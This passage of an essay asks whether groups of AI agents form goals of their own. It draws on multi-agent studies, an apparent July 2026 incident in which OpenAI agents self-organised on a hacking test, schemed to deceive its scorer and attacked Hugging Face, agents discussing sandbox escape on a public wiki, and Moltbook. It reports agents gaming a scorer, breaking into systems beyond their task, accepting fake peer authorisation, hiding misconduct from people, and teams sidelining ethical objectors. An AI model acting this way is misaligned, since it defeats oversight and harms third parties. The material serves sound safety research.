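Fishing boats that share a lake face a problem similar to the one sellers face. Each can take more today, but everyone loses later if the fish run out. For example, if a full lake holds 100 tons of fish and the remaining fish double every month up to that limit, five boats can take a total of 50 tons a month forever. If they take 60, the lake will have only 80 tons the next month.

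*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested language models in three resource-sharing games of this general kind. All but the most powerful models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was important for success. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The agents may not have understood what their harvests would lead to. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to address this by telling each of the five agents how much they can take before the resource starts to shrink. A later experiment, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), also found agents harming themselves by taking too much. It interprets this as a failure of coordination over time rather than the result of each agent rationally pursuing its own interest.

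These failures are evidence against a general tendency for groups of agents to develop a joint aim. Fishing less would have benefited all the members, just as high prices benefit sellers, but many groups failed to do it. Two sellers may find it easier to coordinate because a price cut is easy to see and retaliation mainly hurts the seller that made the cut, whereas an agent that responds to overfishing by catching more fish hurts everyone who shares the lake.

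### Does a cartel have a goal of its own?

The best argument that a cartel has its own goal is that it recovers from disruption. The two pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment returned to high prices after forced cuts and from almost any starting point, so the pair plausibly meets the first condition of the two-part test. It is less clear what outcome the pair was steering toward.

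The two pricing programs were not pursuing the highest combined profit. When one seller had lower costs, maximizing combined profit would have required that seller to expand and the other to sell less. The programs instead settled on prices that gave a disproportionate share of the gains to the less efficient seller and reduced the total somewhat. The pair may have been steering toward high prices as such, but each seller also had its own reason to keep prices high, because cutting them would have reduced its long-run profit. The language-model agents wrote this reason down. They held high prices as an aim, if only as a means to profit, so their cartel fails the second condition.

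Self-interest also explains why the high prices disappeared when Keppo and colleagues made both sellers short-sighted. But someone who thinks the cartel has a goal can reply that different members make a different group, so the result doesn't settle the question. A better experiment would keep the same agents and change which prices are most profitable for them.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests whether sellers punish price cuts. It copies a market and its two language-model agents in the middle of a run, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price, and lets both versions continue with the same random seeds. It counts punishment only if the rival reacts and the cut doesn't pay.

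An experimenter could use such copies to offer each seller a bonus for charging less than 1.60. The bonus would have to be large enough that a seller earned more by taking it, whatever its rival did then or later. Otherwise the sellers might keep their prices high only because the first to cut its price would earn less.

Each agent would first face a simple program that kept charging a high price. If the agent took the bonus, that would suggest it did not value high prices above its own profit. The experimenter would then put the two agents back together. If self-interest explains the cartel, both should take the bonus and prices should stay low. If prices kept climbing back above 1.60, at a loss to both sellers, self-interest would no longer explain the result.

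Even then, one agent might have picked up a preference for high prices from the other's behavior. To check this, the experimenter could show each agent the full price history from the joint run and then pair that agent with the simple program again. If each agent still took the bonus in this test, but the two together gave up the bonus to restore high prices, the evidence that the cartel has a goal of its own would be much stronger.

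## Experiments on AI teams with assigned roles

Companies that use several AI agents usually want them to cooperate on one job. They give each agent a role, such as manager, analyst or programmer. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. The teams did more for the client's business, but their work was more likely to harm other people.

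The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. Shen and colleagues judged it mostly against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should act.

### Ten consulting jobs and two programs

Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs in which the most profitable plan resembled conduct a US regulator had penalized. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. The scenario was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. Other clients wanted to sell more painkillers, cut staff or influence opinion before an election.

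Each consulting team had managers, specialists and interns, who could email the agents on their contact lists at every turn. A communications director gathered their ideas and wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same request, a list of the team's roles and an instruction to simulate the team's discussion before writing. Without the simulated discussion, role-playing alone might have explained any difference between the team's proposal and the single agent's.

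Language models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics grade covered eight areas adapted from the constitution, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divided the work into tickets for the coding agents, which could communicate with one another only by asking for approval of finished work. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted views, false articles, costs and missed cases, so these results didn't depend on a grader's opinion.

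### Better for the client, worse for everyone else

On the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which received high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points. For example, single agents averaged 6.53 on a plan to grow a social media company, while teams averaged 3.41.

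A team can refuse less often than its members would alone, even if its members are no more willing to do harm. If each of ten agents refuses a job 60% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will refuse only about 0.6% of the time. Copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent, but the teams did work somewhat like this. Agents willing to contribute stopped emailing those that refused, and the proposal went ahead without them.

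The graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal, and they were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how closely two raters would have agreed, but the gap is too large to be a quirk of the graders.

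The gaps were smaller in the software tasks, at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Teams of two, four and eight agents all scored lower on ethics than a single agent. The researchers also tested 90 consulting teams that varied in size, roles and chain of command, but these differences had little effect on the gap.

### Two ways to lose a constraint

Transcripts suggested two explanations. The first is that a manager who divides up a task may leave out a requirement that applies to the whole task. The second is that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering the ethical concerns that agents with broad roles raised.

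One run of the news task shows how far this can go. An agent wrote in the project's documentation that the program should minimize the spread of misinformation. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, which gave each one a priority of

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest priority first. The program therefore recommended the articles it considered most likely to be false. Of its top 50, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent whose formula penalized false articles. The team's version also got 4.1 million views to the single agent's 2.7 million, so it looks like a decision to put business first. But the formula would make sense in a program that lists suspicious articles for a fact-checker, so it may simply have been a mistake about what the ranking was for.

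The second explanation is that agents ignored objections. In the consulting teams, some agents emailed colleagues about ethical problems, got no response, and were then left off later emails. Ignoring objections can change a proposal, as the bank's request shows. The bank had noticed that poorer households and some minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, partly through late fees and repeated refinancing. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed financial education and fairer loans instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business.

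A team working on the same request proposed looking for customers in zip codes where household incomes were below $45,000. Some of its agents had raised concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to document business reasons for its choices in case regulators asked. This proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. In another version, the agents' instructions encouraged them to disregard ethics. Some agents still objected, but the others went ahead, and the ethics score fell to 1.6.

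Agents may fail to object even in a formal review. In another run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

Groups of agents also overlook facts that only one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and facts that only one member knew favored the right one. After discussion, groups running most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5, a stronger model, were right about 85% of the time, so more capable models may lose less information this way.

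### Newer Claude models and the GPT models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. All scores in this table are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Team's ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Team's business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Team's business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
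| News | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks, mainly because the teams improved. The single agents behaved about as they had before. On the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. A few consulting teams still produced very unethical plans for the car plant and the election.

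Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams were worse at the business task as well. Claude's constitution may be the wrong standard for OpenAI's models, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's specification. By that standard, single agents did better than teams in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario, where they led by 1.4 points.

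The result therefore doesn't hold for teams of AI agents in general. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that regulators' cases are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that their human raters weren't ethicists. They also don't know whether OpenAI trained these models on its specification. The experiments do establish that a model can follow its specification when working alone and depart from it in a team.

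### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this explains the gap. All four authors also worked on the first study, so this follow-up is not an independent replication, and none seems to exist yet.

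The researchers gave the sepsis and news tasks to five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and type of team. The standard team had a project manager and eight coders who couldn't message one another. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445 even if it treats nobody without sepsis. No program could meet both targets, so the researchers looked at which one each program missed.

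Safety here means the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table gives the number of percentage points by which the standard team fell below a single agent:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable of these models, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. More capable models therefore don't reliably close the gap, although Opus 4.5 had seemed to close it on sepsis. Developers also can't assume that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

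To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every agent's transcript and record whether anyone had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The team running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than the single agent. Agents that noticed harm sometimes argued that it was acceptable, left the problem to a colleague, or said nothing.

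Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the standard team's. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This is strong evidence that the teams did worse largely because nobody checked the whole program, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control which runs included a test. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every finding with a quotation.

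On the news task, the same three behaviors explained only about 16% of the difference, and even that could have been due to chance. Teams on this task rarely noticed any harm.

The researchers also tested ways to fix the teams. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable fix was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write down, before dividing the work, what the complete system had to do to be safe. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. It also worked on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained.

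The two parts of this repair seem to work differently. A safety lead makes it more likely that an agent tests the program and fixes what is wrong. The document hardly changed how often agents tested anything, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

### Why a very large team can keep its constraint

The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem also divided up their work, but no requirement got lost. Zhang and colleagues had a program check every proof the agents submitted, and a proof made of correct steps is correct as a whole. By contrast, each part of a sepsis program can pass its own tests while the complete program sends sick patients home.

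The agents also kept track of the project in a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. In an earlier attempt at the theorem, agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. For safety, the researchers kept the agents off the internet, and a separate program checked every command and file edit before it ran. The experiment shows that a very large team can stay on one task for more than a day, but the task involved no conflict like the one between cost and missed cases. We therefore can't tell whether the team would have kept a second aim that conflicted with the first.

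Organization can matter less when a task is hard to specify. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups chose their own organization, some had assigned roles, and some took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. All three arrangements produced bad games. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting edits mainly by keeping to their own files. That makes their work easier to combine, but it may also leave nobody looking after the whole project, as in the sepsis teams.

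### A lost constraint or a new goal

What these teams did can be explained without supposing that they had a goal of their own. The clients asked for profit, views or savings, and the agents worked toward those aims, but a limit on how to achieve them was lost. Unlike the officials in Merton's essay, who came to value rules for their own sake, the agents need not have come to value anything new.

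The best reply starts from Simon's suggestion to treat an organization's whole set of requirements as its goal. A team that drops one of them then has a different goal. The sepsis task makes this concrete. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging one, so a program that weighs costs against lives should treat a patient when

chance of sepsis × value of catching a case > $3,500

A program that treats everyone whose risk is above 5% acts as if catching a case were worth $70,000, while one that treats only people above 50% acts as if it were worth $7,000. A single agent might build the first program while a team of its copies builds the second. The team would then be acting on a value that none of its members would choose when given the whole task.

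There is some evidence that teams did things a member would not have done alone. Shen and colleagues also gave single Opus 4.1 agents permission to act unethically in the sepsis task. These agents still consistently refused to discharge patients when doing so would endanger the patients' lives, while teams were more willing to do it. In the news task, the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm than the one it approved.

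But a single agent with the whole task isn't quite the same as a member of a team. A coder whose instructions mention only the ranking module may care only about that module while it has that job. To find out whether any member held the team's priorities, an experimenter would have to keep each agent's role, instructions and messages the same and let it decide how the complete program should work. If a coder still chose the cheaper program, that coder would hold the priority itself.

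The two-part test also requires the team to steer toward the outcome. The best candidate is the consulting teams, which went around objectors and finished the proposal. This looks like steering, but the agents that did it had instructions to produce a proposal, so they were pursuing an aim they already held. The software teams show less sign of steering, because a team that seldom tests its program can't be adjusting it to reach a particular number of missed cases.

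The success of the safety lead is also evidence against the team having a goal separate from its members'. If the team had been pursuing savings at patients' expense, we might expect the other agents to undo the lead's changes or find savings elsewhere. Instead, the programs became about as safe as a single agent's. But adding a lead changes the group, as making the sellers short-sighted did. A more informative test would leave the team as it was and secretly replace its finished program with a safer but more expensive one. If each member would keep the safer program when choosing alone, but the team repeatedly found new ways to bring back the cheaper one, putting savings ahead of safety would look much more like a goal of the team.

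The Cooperative AI Foundation offers two explanations for groups that behave worse than their members. Interaction may make each agent worse, or the group may itself be an agent with worse aims. Diffusion of responsibility suggests a third explanation, that the agents may keep their values but never apply them to the group's work as a whole, because each is looking at its own part.

The differences between tasks fit this third explanation best. A team that generally put business ahead of safety should do so whenever the two conflict. With Mythos Preview, the team fell 59 points behind a single agent on sepsis but only 3 points on news, so any priority of its own didn't carry over from one task to the other.

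## The July 2026 incident and other observed agent groups

Researchers assigned roles to the teams in the experiments above. In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents organized itself, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 took part, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had asked for the attack, so the incident is an obvious case to examine for a goal that belonged to the group.

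*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators were staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They base their account on six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

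### How the agents organized themselves

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so the group formed mainly around tasks that agents were stuck on.

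On July 8, an agent that was stuck noticed that other agents could read what it wrote in a shared part of the system, and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there. About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second began assigning work to hundreds of others.

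Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

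The agents also invented rules for sharing things. They could ask others to hold off, veto a proposal, or name an owner for a file. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent.

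Most of this work went into looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer. The agents soon had correct answers that they had obtained by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject those answers. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

On July 11, after one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part in the attack. Most were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

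The group plausibly meets the first condition of the two-part test, because it tried several approaches to the scorer at once and moved to a new one when an opportunity appeared. The second condition is harder to meet, because an agent with an impossible task wanted to pass before it met the others. A general way to get past the scorer would have helped them all, so the group's main aim looks like one its members shared.

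### A shared means to separate ends

On the simplest reading, each agent cared about its own task and cooperated because cooperation helped. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits, and list the reasons in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
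| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Help peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but the top two reasons are so common that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that nearly every agent could see a possible benefit for its own task.

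The agents' sudden turn to one project is less surprising given how much they had in common. About 95% ran on the same model, many had the same kind of problem, and all were reading the same message board. If one copy of the model thought that the break-in was its best chance, most of the others probably would too. Some agents also went along with the others, as models do in the conformity experiments. One recognized that the attack was outside the scope of its task but went ahead partly because its peers were doing it.

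The end of the attack also fits this reading. The main coordinator had sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and it seemed to lose interest after they found none. However, its transcript ends soon afterward, and early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the attack's 11 most important coordinators. We therefore can't tell whether the group would have given up by itself.

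Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why agents risked failing their own tasks. Some did experiments that were likely to end their run, so that the others could learn from the result. The coordinator often had a long-running agent recruit volunteers for these experiments, and recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that the information would save hundreds and asked it to honor its commitment.

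These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent had invented one of the risky experiments but called off its own part when its turn came, because it decided that the danger to its task was too great.

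Still, an agent with no chance of passing has nothing to gain from helping, and self-interest doesn't explain why it would take the trouble.

### A trained inclination to help peers

A slight concern for other agents would be enough to explain the sacrifices. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of passing if it carries on, and ending its run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, ending the run would lose 0.04 passes for the agent and add two among the others. The agent would therefore end its run if it valued another agent's pass at more than a fiftieth of its own.

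The transcripts contain direct evidence of such concern. Agents often wrote that a discovery would help their peers but not themselves, and then shared it anyway. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding, in which an agent would work only on its own task while urging the others to do the work that benefited everyone. They found a few explicit trades of favors, but these were a very small part of the activity.

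OpenAI traces this behavior to training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents and to communicate with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. According to the company's technical report, training reinforced this habit, and its more serious forms, such as sharing data with agents that shouldn't have had it, rose sharply over one training run. OpenAI based this analysis on its own data, and the outside investigators didn't examine how the behavior arose.

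The agents' habit of regrouping also seems to come from new copies of the model having the same idea, rather than from one group persistently rebuilding a meeting place it had lost. OpenAI cleared an earlier message board on July 6, during repairs after an outage. By July 8, agents in new runs had set up two more, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other. Agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes twice, several hours apart.

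A tendency to cooperate can also make agents too willing to take orders. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as real authorization. Only three to six agents considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none did. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, much as agents in the sepsis teams left problems to a colleague.

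If this explanation is right, each copy of the model was willing to help, even if that willingness appeared only when there was someone to help. The agents would then have shared a goal that nobody had intended to give them. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests much of the problem depended on how OpenAI had set up the individual agents.

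### A collective agent

Some of the evidence suggests that the group was becoming an agent. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The group also had assignments, owners and vetoes, early forms of the procedures that Pettit thinks a group agent needs to decide what to do next. Its work outlasted individual members, and agents that found the board after July 13 adopted a method that earlier ones had developed for proving who wrote a message.

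In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents acted as a tribe instead of a swarm, because they developed norms, made sacrifices and built lasting institutions. Morris also thinks that their reasoning shows them becoming conscious of themselves as a community. The agents used words such as "collective", but an agent can do that without being conscious of itself as part of a community. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of mailboxes, vetoes and signatures, so it is not surprising that the agents developed human-looking institutions within days.

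The group was also far from unified. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents to people who improvise new ways to communicate after a disaster, and concludes that the group is best described as "a distribution of responses, rather than a single actor."

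Simon also separates how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true. The agents coordinated for days around a false belief about the scorer. They had taken it from a document and confirmed it to one another, though none of them had seen the check take place. This doesn't count against a group goal, because an agent can pursue a goal on the basis of a mistake. But the false belief doesn't have to belong to the group either, since the members held it individually.

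The same is true of the wish to make the collective more powerful, the most plausible candidate for a new goal. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident, but a goal that spreads this way becomes shared. Even if the group was a collective agent, it could have been pursuing only what its members wanted. Neither investigation identified an outcome that the group kept steering toward but no agent was pursuing.

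### Limits of the investigation

Gaps in the evidence make it harder to choose between these explanations. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But one redacted passage described how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, information that would help show whether the inclination to help peers came from training.

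The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to read them. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. Such exaggeration would make the group look more like a single agent than it was.

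The investigators also couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. This kept them from running the most useful experiments, such as giving one copy of the model a possible task and seeing whether it would still help the others.

Critics objected that an investigation isn't truly independent when the company under investigation sets its scope and can edit the result. OpenAI had limited the work to seven questions and to events before July 14, although agents had used message boards since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems by July 19. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's report broadly matches theirs, but this is weak confirmation because OpenAI drew partly on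 their investigation.

### Agents on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents had also gathered outside its systems. A team including Sydney Von Arx found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages to a German programming wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents used 3,700 names, but one agent could have used several. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were trading answers on a timed test and that volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered.

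The agents made backup copies of their pages when the wiki's moderator began deleting them. Simon treats this as a norm that emerged in response to a threat. It is also a small example of steering, because the agents kept their channel open when conditions changed. But an agent that wanted answers had its own reason to save the page that contained them. The messages also rarely described the group as a collective, and only three of the 18,000 called it a "swarm".

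### Moltbook

The largest open population of agents that researchers have studied is on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Agents discussed their own consciousness, wrote manifestos against humanity and founded a religion based on crustaceans. If these themes had arisen from the agents' interactions, they might have been early signs of common aims.

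Many of the agents weren't acting alone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A person could also post as an agent directly. To estimate how much of the activity people had prompted, Li used the fact that the agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals. For each agent that had posted at least five times, Li calculated

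CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV (coefficient of variation) of about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has a CoV above 1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced:

| Type of agent | Share of 9,838 agents |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
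| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook to check the method, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterward. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours, far more than their usual share, as one would expect if people were actively running them. But a second check, which looked for promotional and similar content, found no significant link with timing, so the percentages are rough. An agent that posts on schedule may also be following its owner's written instructions, so even the 15.3% aren't necessarily pursuing their own aims.

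Li also looked for the first agents to post about six widespread themes. Four themes led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. None started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting in close coordination, produced 32% of all comments before the site intervened.

Studies of how the agents influenced one another also found little sign of a common aim. *Agents in the Wild* reports that governance, economies and organized religion appeared within three to five days, but describes the interaction behind them as "structurally hollow", with only 4.1% reciprocity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that the agents interacted extensively but hardly changed their behavior in response, and that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. Such a population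 could repeat the same phrases for weeks without pursuing a common goal.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that about 185,000 active agents show many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. But human communities show these regularities without having a common goal, so the regularities are poor evidence that the agents have one. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents' activity may largely imitate social media, or may be a kind of social behavior that differs sharply from people's.

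Moltbook had many times more agents than the July group, so size and the ability to talk don't seem to be enough to produce a common aim. The July agents mostly ran on one model, shared a problem and could work on it for days. Moltbook's agents had different owners and instructions, and no shared task.

Researchers also know much less about why Moltbook's agents acted as they did. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone can't establish how much people prompted the agents, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) says that the agents' instructions and incentives aren't visible enough to show whether the agents had stable objectives. Even if hundreds of accounts had clearly worked toward one outcome, a single owner could have given them all the same instruction.

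## How a group's own goal could be detected

Researchers could see what Moltbook's agents posted but couldn't tell what goals the agents had. More posts wouldn't have solved this, because even a complete record of a group's behavior is consistent with many different goals. Narrowing them down requires changing the group's situation and comparing what the group does with what it would do under each possible goal.

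### Why behavior alone doesn't identify a goal

An observer who logs everything that three warehouse agents do in a year can write down a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of actions and 0 to every other. The group has maximized this function, but she could write such a function for any group, even one that acted at random. The constant utility function from the first section also fits every group. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions.

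The same behavior can fit several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so ending up in the hole isn't evidence of what the mouse wants. Similarly, if every plan open to an AI team would use up its monthly budget, spending the whole budget doesn't show that the team was trying to.

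Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher models the system and its possible goals. The result does depend on those choices, but some descriptions are still better than others. Two descriptions that fit past records equally well may give different predictions of what the system will do after a change, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

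*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. If someone rewired the switch so that it cooled the room, a person using it to get warm would soon stop, but the thermostat would keep turning it on and make the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent in this sense.

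### Comparing a model of the members with a model of one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. Their method compares two models of the same system:

1. The detailed model contains every member. It describes what happens, such as each member's actions and their results, and also the rules behind it, which are how each member chooses and how the world responds. A member's rule can depend on the other rules, as a seller's pricing policy depends on its rival's.
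2. The simple model replaces the group with one agent.
3. A translation connects the two. It specifies which parts of the detailed model correspond to each part of the simple one, and how to convert both results and interventions. An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes, such as paying more for a certain outcome.
4. The experimenter makes a change in the detailed model and the corresponding change in the simple one, then compares the results.

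The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that the translation covers,

translated result of y in the detailed model = result of translated y in the simple model

The simple model's results must match the detailed model's, whether the experimenter changes nothing or changes several rules at once. Researchers call this relationship a causal abstraction. Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by its individual molecules. In the strong version, every possible setting of the simple model's rules must also correspond to something an experimenter could do in the detailed model.

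A group counts as a collective agent if it has a valid simple model and the single agent in that model meets the definition from the first section. That agent must play a best response to some utility function in every situation, and it must not behave the same way in all of them. The utility function then describes the group's goal. This makes Dennett's idea of predicting a system from its supposed goals precise enough to test on a group.

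### The actor–critic pair in numbers

In the actor–critic pair from the first section, the critic predicts rewards and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Jørgensen and colleagues analyze a small version with two actions and two possible results. For example, suppose a robot can turn left or right and ends up in either the kitchen or the garden. Turning left leads to the garden 20% of the time, and turning right leads there 70% of the time. The robot finds a reward 90% of the time in the garden and 10% of the time in the kitchen.

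The critic loses the square of its error, so its best prediction for each action is the average reward:

prediction = chance of kitchen × reward rate in kitchen + chance of garden × reward rate in garden

For a left turn this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. An experimenter can then swap the two rooms' reward rates and let the critic learn again:

| | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | The actor turns |
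|---|---|---|---|
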